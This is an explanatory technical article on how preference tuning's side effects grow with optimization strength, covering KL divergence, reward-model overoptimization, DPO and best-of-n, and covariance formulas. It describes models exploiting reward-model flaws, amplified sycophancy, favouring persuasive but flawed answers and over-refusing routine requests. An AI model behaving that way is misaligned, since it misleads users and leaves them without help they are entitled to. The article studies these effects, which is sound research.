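# How the side effects of preference tuning grow with optimization strength in language models

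## Preference tuning and the qualities it leaves unscored

Preference tuning is the stage of language model training that uses judgments about which of two answers is better. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This teaches it how text tends to continue, but not necessarily how to answer a question well. Developers have no formula for a good answer that a computer could maximize, so they collect comparisons from people or another AI model and use them to train the language model towards the kind of answer that is preferred.

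The comparisons used in preference tuning capture only part of what people want. Tuning can also change qualities they don't capture, such as how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, how varied its answers are, or how readily it agrees with a user who is wrong. Developers need to know how much these qualities change as tuning gets stronger, and whether they change smoothly.

### One prompt through the pipeline

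Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date tomorrow, a bike ride to the beach, and would like tips.

A model that has only been pre-trained might summarize the post or continue it with more forum chatter. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on posts paired with their authors' summaries until it normally responds with a summary. For the beach post, the SFT model of Stiennon and colleagues produced a serviceable summary that mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring, but leaves out the cycling and the nervousness.

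A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the model in training, viewed as this probability distribution, is called the policy. Sampling from it twice with the same prompt usually gives two different summaries. A human labeler reads both and picks the better one. People often disagree about which is better. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same process for InstructGPT, an early general-purpose assistant from OpenAI. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different labeler would have reversed roughly one comparison in four.

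The next step turns the choices into scores. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer, so that it reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). This is the reward model. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the probability of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

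The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each an even chance, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The data don't record why a labeler chose one summary over the other, so the reward model has to infer the reason from whatever the winning summaries have in common.

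### RLHF, DPO and best-of-n

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring summaries more probable. A frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model, serves as an anchor. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The penalty coefficient β sets the price of that movement, and a smaller β permits stronger optimization.

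Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores can still be trusted. After this training, their model's summary of the beach post included the first date, the cycling and the nerves. It also ended with a "Thanks!" and was three words longer than the SFT summary.

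Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known property of the RLHF objective. An answer's probability under the ideal policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. So one can work out an answer's reward from how much more probable it has become relative to the reference model, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, into the formula in place of reward scores and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability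 relative to the rejected one's, with most weight on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

In theory, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy from the same comparisons and the same β. Actual training runs stop before reaching the optimum and use limited data, so the resulting policies can differ.

Best-of-n involves no further training. The reference model writes n summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. With n = 1, the user sees the reference model's ordinary output. As n grows, the chosen summary comes from higher in the reference model's range of scores.

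All these methods have a setting that makes the optimization stronger or weaker, whether β, n, or the number of training steps or passes through the data.

### What the score leaves out

A side effect is a change in a quality that the training signal does not score directly. It can be an improvement. For example, InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages other than English and to answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) offers a way to make this definition precise. For any feature of an answer that can be expressed as a number, such as 1 if the answer endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not, the side effect is the feature's average under the tuned policy minus its average under the reference model.

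Some qualities are missing from the score altogether. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for example, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tuned a model to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They expected that without the penalty, a policy maximizing a sentiment score would produce incoherent text.

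Diversity and calibration go unscored for a more basic reason, because a standard reward model scores one answer at a time and both qualities are properties of many answers together. Diversity depends on how much answers to the same prompt differ from one another, and calibration on whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' per-answer average does not cover these qualities either, so researchers measure them separately.

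Preference tuning does not necessarily change a quality that the score leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF on a set of exams, and the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions. Whether tuning changes an unscored quality depends mathematically on how that quality varies with the reward.

Reward models do score other qualities, but give them the wrong value. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They made the pairs by having a language model rewrite each answer to increase a feature such as vagueness or jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed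 with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. For list formatting, they disagreed on only about 15%, because people liked the lists too.

The result for flattery points to a different source of error. The reward models gave answers that agreed with the user the higher score about as often as people preferred them. A reward model can mispredict what its labelers prefer, but it can also accurately learn a preference that they would not defend on reflection. More accurate reward modelling would help only with the mispredictions.

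The score captures other qualities through a correlate, a feature that usually accompanies them. Length is the standard example of such a feature. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. After correcting for length, the preference for their summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points. The largest model still won about 65% of the time, so most of its advantage did not come from length.

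Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some labelers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy. In InstructGPT, the trait that correlated with high ratings was probably hedging. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the finished model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them.

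A correlate works well enough as a stand-in for a quality while the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two still go together there. Stronger optimization can produce answers that have much of the correlate but little of the quality. The initial correlation can be weak. In a sample of the training data for the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, when only one of two answers contained jargon, labelers had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have learned to misjudge the value of jargon from this slight preference, so there is no sharp line between a wrong score and a correlate.

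Correlates are also linked to one another, which makes them hard to remove one at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of answer, with four runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer open-ended factual questions less accurately. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Ordinary RLHF, with no length penalty, left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, at least in this experiment and at this strength.

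### What a dose-response curve adds

The simplest way to look for a side effect is to measure a quality before and after tuning. A dose-response curve shows how that quality changes across several optimization strengths, with the model, data and reward held fixed. The name comes from pharmacology, where a drug that helps at one dose may do nothing at half that dose and cause harm at twice that dose.

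Suppose a model answers 80% of factual questions correctly before tuning and 70% afterwards, and that tuning moved it 20 nats from the reference model (nats measure KL divergence). Accuracy may have fallen steadily by half a point per nat, in which case stopping at 10 nats would have limited the loss to five points. It may have held at 80% up to 15 nats and then dropped, in which case stopping at 10 would have avoided the loss entirely. Or it may have climbed to 84% before falling, in which case some tuning would have been better than none. The two measurements fit all three possibilities equally well, even though each calls for a different decision. They are even less useful for predicting accuracy at 40 nats.

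Stronger optimization can reverse an early gain. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment to label comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n. As optimization increased, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The range where the two diverge is called over-optimization. If the gold reward had been measured only before optimization and at the point where it fell back to its starting level, the results would have shown no effect.

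The researchers chose a formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of human judgment. However, gold reward measures overall quality, and its curve need not match the curve for calibration or any other single quality.

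Several of the best-known findings about side effects compare only two points, before and after tuning. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a widely reproduced pair of charts, based on part of a multiple-choice test, showing that the pre-trained model's confidence closely matches its accuracy and the post-trained model's does not. Post-training had several components, and the charts don't separate their effects or show how the miscalibration developed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. The pre-trained and SFT versions were better calibrated, and the version with DPO added was significantly miscalibrated. This points to the DPO stage as the cause, but DPO was tested at only one strength.

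Complaints about excessive refusals began with little evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recalls a 2023 chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. This is a single observation of a finished product, and Lambert notes that the instructions given to a deployed model can also contribute to such behaviour.

InstructGPT's developers are often cited for finding that scores on several standard language tests dropped after RLHF, which they called an alignment tax. They also varied β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, to see whether keeping the model closer to the reference would prevent the losses. As β rose, the reward fell significantly, and scores on the two reading comprehension tests they tracked never fully recovered.

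## Measuring how hard a model has been optimized

The InstructGPT experiment varied β, and the best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues varied n. Both made the optimization stronger, but there is no fixed conversion between β and n. Developers choose both in advance. Steps and epochs indicate the amount of training, while KL divergence has to be measured from the resulting policy. Any of these can be the horizontal axis of a dose-response curve, and the choice affects the curve's shape.

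### KL divergence

For a single prompt x, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x)]

where the average runs over answers y sampled from the policy. If the policy and the reference model are identical, the KL divergence is zero. At 1 nat, the policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times.

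Nobody can compute the KL divergence between a tuned model π and its reference model π_ref exactly, because a language model can produce infinitely many answers. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe the usual workaround of sampling some answers from the tuned model and averaging the difference in log probability. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. Many software libraries use a correction proposed by John Schulman, which adds π_ref/π − 1 to each difference. The correction rules out negative values but can make the noise much worse.

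Amini and colleagues propose a steadier estimate. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token, so at each position in a sampled answer, they can calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Adding these values along the answer gives an estimate that is never noisier than the usual one. It was the most stable of the estimates they compared on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive movie reviews. Noisier methods with few samples may rank two policies with similar KL divergences in the wrong order.

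An answer's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers tend to have higher KL. If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, a 40-token summary has a KL of 2 nats and a 400-token essay has a KL of 20. A policy's KL can therefore rise because it learns to write longer answers, even if its drift per token stays the same. Dividing by length removes this effect but hides changes concentrated in a few tokens. For example, the first few words often determine whether an answer is a refusal. A shift of 4 nats in those words, averaged over 400 tokens, looks negligible at 0.01 nats per token. The KL values in the rest of this section are per answer.

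The measured distance also depends on the choice of prompts, since researchers usually report an average over a set of them. A policy tuned to summarize Reddit posts may have moved 10 nats on Reddit posts but a very different distance on the trivia questions used to test its calibration. The average also hides differences between prompts within the set.

Finally, KL divergence is insensitive to answers that the policy has stopped giving, because the samples come from the policy. Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer 10% of the time, and the tuned policy never gives it but keeps all other answers in the same proportions. The KL divergence is then only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats, even though a whole class of minority answers has disappeared.

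### Steps, epochs and β

Training steps are easy to count, but how far each step moves the model depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the reward, and changes during a run. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty. A side effect that grows in proportion to KL would therefore seem to accelerate when plotted against steps.

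An epoch is one pass through the training data, so its length depends on the size of the dataset. With 92,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, an epoch is about 720 steps, and with ten times as many pairs it is about 7,200. Two epochs also differ from one epoch on twice as much data, because in the second epoch the policy has already trained on every pair.

The penalty coefficient β has a precise meaning in theory. In symbols, the ideal policy for the RLHF objective is

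π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The tilt strength t = 1/β sets how steeply this policy favours answers with a higher reward. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by one point, the ideal policy picks the higher-reward one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.01 makes the tilt another ten times stronger but barely changes these probabilities.

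The same example shows why β is hard to compare between experiments. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, and reward models differ in their scale. A run may also stop well short of the ideal policy. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

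How a developer implements the penalty can matter as much as the value of β. Some software subtracts the KL estimate from each answer's reward, while other software adds it to the training loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared several implementations on two models with seven to eight billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers, with no learned reward model.

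Subtracting the usual KL estimate from the reward gives the intended penalty, but adding it to the loss gives a gradient that averages exactly zero. The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the increases and decreases cancel out over its own samples. Adding the estimate to the loss should therefore behave like training with no penalty at any β, and in practice some runs that did this became unstable. Using Schulman's estimate in the loss, which is common in current software, doesn't apply the intended penalty either, but Shah and colleagues' runs with it were stable. Two papers that both report β = 0.1 may therefore have applied penalties of quite different strengths.

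### Best-of-n

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from a short calculation. Suppose that no two sampled answers are ever identical and no two rewards are ever equal. Rank all possible answers by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a random answer from the reference model is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. Selecting the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. Among the selected answers, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

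KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that this value, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. They also showed that the selected answer beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that made the selection.

| n | KL at most (nats) | Win rate at most |
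|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

At larger values of n, each fourfold increase adds about 1.4 nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference model even when n is very large.

The formula is exact only in the limit where every answer's probability goes to zero, but it is a good approximation as long as the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ = 1/10,000, the error is below 0.05 nats. Essays and long summaries should usually meet this condition.

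The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, ln n − (n − 1)/n, often overestimates the divergence when answers are short and factual. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers. The KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. They also tested a Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula well off even at n of about 20. A best-of-n curve for factual accuracy that uses the formula may therefore greatly overstate the policy's distance from the reference model.

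The value of n also does not indicate how accurate the reward model is. Best-of-64 applies the same selection pressure whether the reward model's scores track quality closely or barely at all.

### Equal KL, different side effects

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n chooses among the reference model's answers. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one, and some of the resulting drift is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a good scale within a single method but a poor one for comparing methods. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against the score of the reward model being optimized, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

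Policies that have moved equally far from the reference model can also differ in their side effects. Suppose the reference model agrees with mistaken users half the time. A policy that always agrees with them but is otherwise unchanged has moved only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on those prompts. Another policy could move just as far by changing its punctuation and formatting, with no effect on agreement. Keeping only the answers with some property moves a policy ln(1/w) nats, where w is the share of the reference model's answers that already have it. The more common a behaviour already is, the less a policy has to move to make it universal.

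The direction of movement can also vary with the amount of KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that an answer's length predicted more of the change in its log probability after DPO when the policy had a small KL budget (the amount of KL that training allows) than when it had a large one. This suggests that the early part of a curve may reflect simple features such as length, with other features becoming more important later. Many researchers, including Beirami and colleagues, take a low KL as a sign that a model has kept its other abilities, but whether it has kept them depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size.

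### The curve for the rewarded quality

The gold reward is a useful baseline for judging side effects because it measures how much benefit a given amount of optimization brings. Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the labels for testing. The smaller reward models had between three million and three billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion. They set the gold reward to zero at the starting policy, so the curves show gains and losses relative to no optimization.

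With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted two formulas to the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The paper writes α and β for the coefficients a and b, but its β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Multiplying out the best-of-n formula gives a·√KL − b·KL. The benefit grows with the square root of KL and the harm grows in proportion to KL, so the harm eventually exceeds the benefit. In the reinforcement learning formula, the harm grows more slowly. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small. The researchers tried a version without this flaw, but it extrapolated worse.

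Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400. The gain at the peak is 1.25, but it is already 0.99 at n = 16 and 1.15 at n = 64, so most of the benefit comes early. At n = 60,000, the gain is still 1.16. It doesn't return to zero until a KL of 25 nats, which would require about 200 billion samples per prompt. With these numbers, a developer would run out of computing power long before best-of-n seriously reduced the gold reward.

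For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL, compared with four times for best-of-n. Further training also takes much less compute than drawing billions of samples, so a policy can reach that range. Coefficients from one formula can't be used in the other. For example, a = 1 and b = 0.2 would put the reinforcement learning peak at nearly 3,000 nats.

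These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. The paper tracks the answer selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n increases. At n = 10 the answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. By n = 100 it is a confused sentence about a tornado, scoring −0.34. At n = 30,000 it is a pothole, which scores 0.55 and is arguably a decent answer. The smaller reward model's score never falls during this sequence.

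The experiment captures only the errors a small reward model makes in imitating a larger one, not the errors people make when their choices don't reflect what they really want.

### DPO and decline within one epoch

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written summaries in the dataset.

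All three methods showed the rise and fall, although IPO was less prone to the decline. IPO also generally ended at a lower KL for the same β, which is another reason not to compare β across methods. A smaller experiment with DPO and SLiC on a Gemma model and a different dataset showed a similar trend.

The decline often began during the first epoch. With a large KL budget (a small β), policies tended to do best after about a quarter of that epoch, and then the win rate fell while KL kept rising. A caption in the appendix instead links the early decline to low KL budgets, which conflicts with the main text. A developer who tested only at the end of each epoch would have missed the best version of the policy.

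The training metrics would not have revealed it either. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the policy ranked preferred answers above rejected ones was clearly related to the win rate. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of two answers compare, so very different policies can have the same loss. For example, there might be three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset in which one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always gives C, provided that A and B remain equally unlikely.

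Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the same kind of curve as their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula describes it, and the two could give quite different predictions at a much higher KL.

### How much KL the preference data can support

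Gao and colleagues fitted their curves without a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M)

The formula treats tuning like picking the best answer from a pool. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers lies about σ·√(2 ln N) above the average. A budget of K nats allows a choice from roughly e^K answers. The comparisons also limit the pool, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to any given prompt. The smaller pool limits the gain to at most σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))). Aouad and colleagues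 also show that a suitable dataset and reward model can come within a constant factor of this limit.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The square root of ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It accounted for about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy, with about a third differing from the gold model's preference. Reweighting the sampled answers by their reward, as the ideal RLHF policy would, gave similar results.

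The evidence strongly favours logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or its square root. The exact form is less certain, because plain ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The experiments involved no policy training. Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget based on these results could be wrong for reinforcement learning.

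The main implication for developers is that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as large an n, but the extra gain is modest. If M is 100,000 and p is 1%, the limit on useful KL is about 7.6 nats and the largest possible gain is 3.9σ. Raising M to a million increases these to 9.9 nats and 4.5σ. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so developers can use the rule to adjust a budget that already works, but not to choose the first one. The rule may also fail for small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

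Increasing KL beyond the budget can't raise the best attainable gold reward, but it can still change the policy in other ways, such as by harming calibration or diversity. A budget set by this rule is therefore an upper limit, and a developer who cares about a particular side effect may need to stop well below it.

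## Why raising a reward moves qualities it ignores

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but not which qualities changed. Those changes depend on how each quality varies with the reward among the reference model's answers. For an idealized version of RLHF, a short calculation gives the change in any quality at any optimization strength. It also explains how a quality can improve under light tuning but get worse under strong tuning with the same reward and data.

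### The ideal policy

With the tilt strength t = 1/β and its normalizer written out, the ideal policy for the RLHF objective is

π_t(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(t·r(x, y)) / Z_t(x)

where the normalizer Z_t(x) is the average of exp(t·r) over the reference model's answers to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms, which gives t·r = ln(π_t/π_ref) + ln Z_t. Substituting this for the reward in the RLHF objective gives, for any policy π,

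E_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/t = [ln Z_t − KL(π ‖ π_t)]/t

Only the last KL term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_t and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well.

Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative probability, however large t becomes. Ideal tuning only moves probability from lower-reward answers to higher-reward ones, so an unscored quality changes because it is more common at some reward levels than at others. This movement also turns mild preferences into near-certain choices, which reduces diversity.

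### Side effects as covariances

Let g(x, y) be a numerical feature of an answer, such as 1 for a factual error and 0 for none. Its average under the ideal policy is E_ref[g·exp(t·r)]/Z_t. Subtracting its average under the reference model, and remembering that Z_t is E_ref[exp(t·r)], gives

E_t[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(t·r)) / Z_t

Shapira and colleagues prove this identity to explain sycophancy, but it holds for any bounded feature. The right-hand side involves only the reward and the reference model's answers, so the reward model does not have to represent the feature. If answers with the feature tend to receive high rewards for some other reason, tuning makes the feature more common.

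Tuning multiplies the odds of a yes-or-no feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of exp(t·r) among the reference model's answers with the feature and m₀ is the average among those without it. Shapira and colleagues point out that the feature's probability barely changes when the reference model almost always or almost never shows it. This becomes less reliable as t grows, because m₁/m₀ can become very large.

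The identity applies to each prompt separately, and the overall side effect is the average over prompts, so differences between prompts do not contribute to it. If hard questions bring both lower rewards and more errors, for example, that pattern does not itself change the error rate, because tuning changes only the answers. A researcher who pools all prompts and correlates reward with errors could therefore predict the wrong direction for the side effect.

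Best-of-n has a similar identity. Let U be an answer's reward quantile (its rank from 0 to 1, as in the KL calculation for best-of-n). Selection multiplies the answer's probability by n·U^(n−1), so

E_n[g] − E_ref[g] = n · Cov_ref(g, U^(n−1))

The proof assumes that no two sampled answers tie for the highest reward. Apart from that, the identity describes best-of-n exactly, whereas the formula for π_t describes the result of training only in an ideal limit.

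Best-of-n depends only on how the reward ranks answers, so stretching the reward scale has no effect on it. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as probable as it was under the reference model. A behaviour that appears in 1% of the reference model's answers can therefore appear in at most 16% of answers under best-of-16.

### Weak optimization

When t is small, exp(t·r) is approximately 1 + t·r and Z_t is close to 1. The identity then simplifies to

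E_t[g] − E_ref[g] ≈ t · Cov_ref(g, r)

At first, the change is linear in t and has the same sign as the covariance between the feature and the reward. A yes-or-no feature therefore becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't. In best-of-n experiments by Shapira and colleagues, this comparison correctly predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

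Similarly, at every strength t, the slope of the curve is Cov_t(g, r), the covariance of g and r under the policy at that strength. If g is the reward itself, the slope is the reward's variance, which is never negative, so the average reward of the ideal policy never falls as t increases. For any other feature, the covariance can change sign as the mix of answers changes, and the curve then switches between rising and falling.

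The straight line becomes a square root when the horizontal axis is KL divergence. At small t, KL is approximately t²·Var_ref(r)/2, so

E_t[g] − E_ref[g] ≈ ρ · sd(g) · √(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between the feature and the reward, and sd(g) is the feature's standard deviation, both under the reference model. A side effect that rises steeply over the first fraction of a nat and then flattens may be growing at a constant rate in t. The bend alone is not evidence that the effect is levelling off.

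### A reversal, worked through

Suppose that a reward model gives 1 to the 80% of a model's answers to a question that are sound, 0 to the 19% that are plainly flawed, and 3 to the 1% that are flawed but persuasive. The ideal policy changes the mix as follows.

| t | Plainly flawed | Persuasive but flawed | Sound | All flawed | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 1.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
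| 0.5 | 12.2% | 2.9% | 84.9% | 15.1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 39.8% | 58.3% | 41.7% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 3.41 |

Before tuning, flawed answers have an average reward of 0.15, and sound answers have a reward of 1. The covariance between being flawed and the reward is −0.136, so the share of flawed answers initially falls by 13.6 percentage points per unit of t. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be 6.4% at t = 1 and negative at t = 2.

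The actual share at strength t is

(0.19 + 0.01·e^(3t)) / (0.19 + 0.01·e^(3t) + 0.80·e^t)

The term 0.01·e^(3t), which comes from the persuasive answers, causes the turn. It starts 80 times smaller than the term for sound answers, but each unit of t multiplies it by about 20 and the sound term by only 2.7. Without the persuasive answers, the flawed share would keep falling towards zero.

The flawed share is lowest at t = 0.75, where it is 14.4%. By then, persuasive answers make up a third of the flawed ones, so the average reward of flawed answers has risen to 1, the same as for sound answers. Further tuning raises the flawed share, which is back at 20% by t = 1.36, where the KL divergence is only 0.34 nats. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.83 at t = 0 to 2.66 at t = 3.

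Under best-of-n, the share of flawed answers also falls and then rises, but the initial fall is much larger than under the ideal RLHF policy. The selected answer is flawed if all n samples are plainly flawed or at least one is persuasive, which has probability 0.19^n + 1 − 0.99^n. That is 5.6% at n = 2, 3.7% at n = 3, 14.9% at n = 16 and 47.4% at n = 64. The initial fall is large because sampling two or three answers removes most of the plainly flawed ones but can at most double or triple the share of persuasive ones. Raising the reward of persuasive answers from 3 to 30 wouldn't change these figures, but the ideal RLHF policy would then already give flawed answers more than 99.9% of the time at t = 0.5.

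Shapira and colleagues construct a reversal in the other direction, where sycophancy first rises and then falls because a few corrections of the user receive very high rewards. A reversal doesn't need a small group of outliers, either. If rewards are normally distributed within each group, tuning changes the log odds of a flawed answer by

t·(difference in mean reward) + t²·(difference in variance)/2

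where both differences are flawed minus sound. The second term always wins eventually, so the group with the more variable rewards ends up favoured. For example, if flawed answers score one point lower on average, with a variance of 1.5 against 1 for sound answers, their share falls until t = 2 and passes its starting level at t = 4.

A developer could in principle predict such a curve before training. Aouad and colleagues weighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by exp(t·r), and the same weights would give the average of any other feature. But the prediction can't include answers that never appear in the sample. In the example above, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no persuasive ones, in which case the predicted share of flawed answers would fall steadily. If only one answer in 10,000 were persuasive, even a sample of 8,192 would have a 44% chance of containing none.

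### The most that a given KL allows

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits side effects without any knowledge of the reward. If a quality has a score between 0 and 1, then

|E_π[g] − E_ref[g]| ≤ √(KL/2)

The same result follows from the proof that Aouad and colleagues give for their limit on reward. They show that a policy with a KL divergence of K can raise a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ by at most K/s + s·σ²/2, for any positive number s. Choosing s to make this bound as small as possible gives σ·√(2K). The same argument works for a quantity between 0 and 1 with σ = 1/2, which gives √(K/2).

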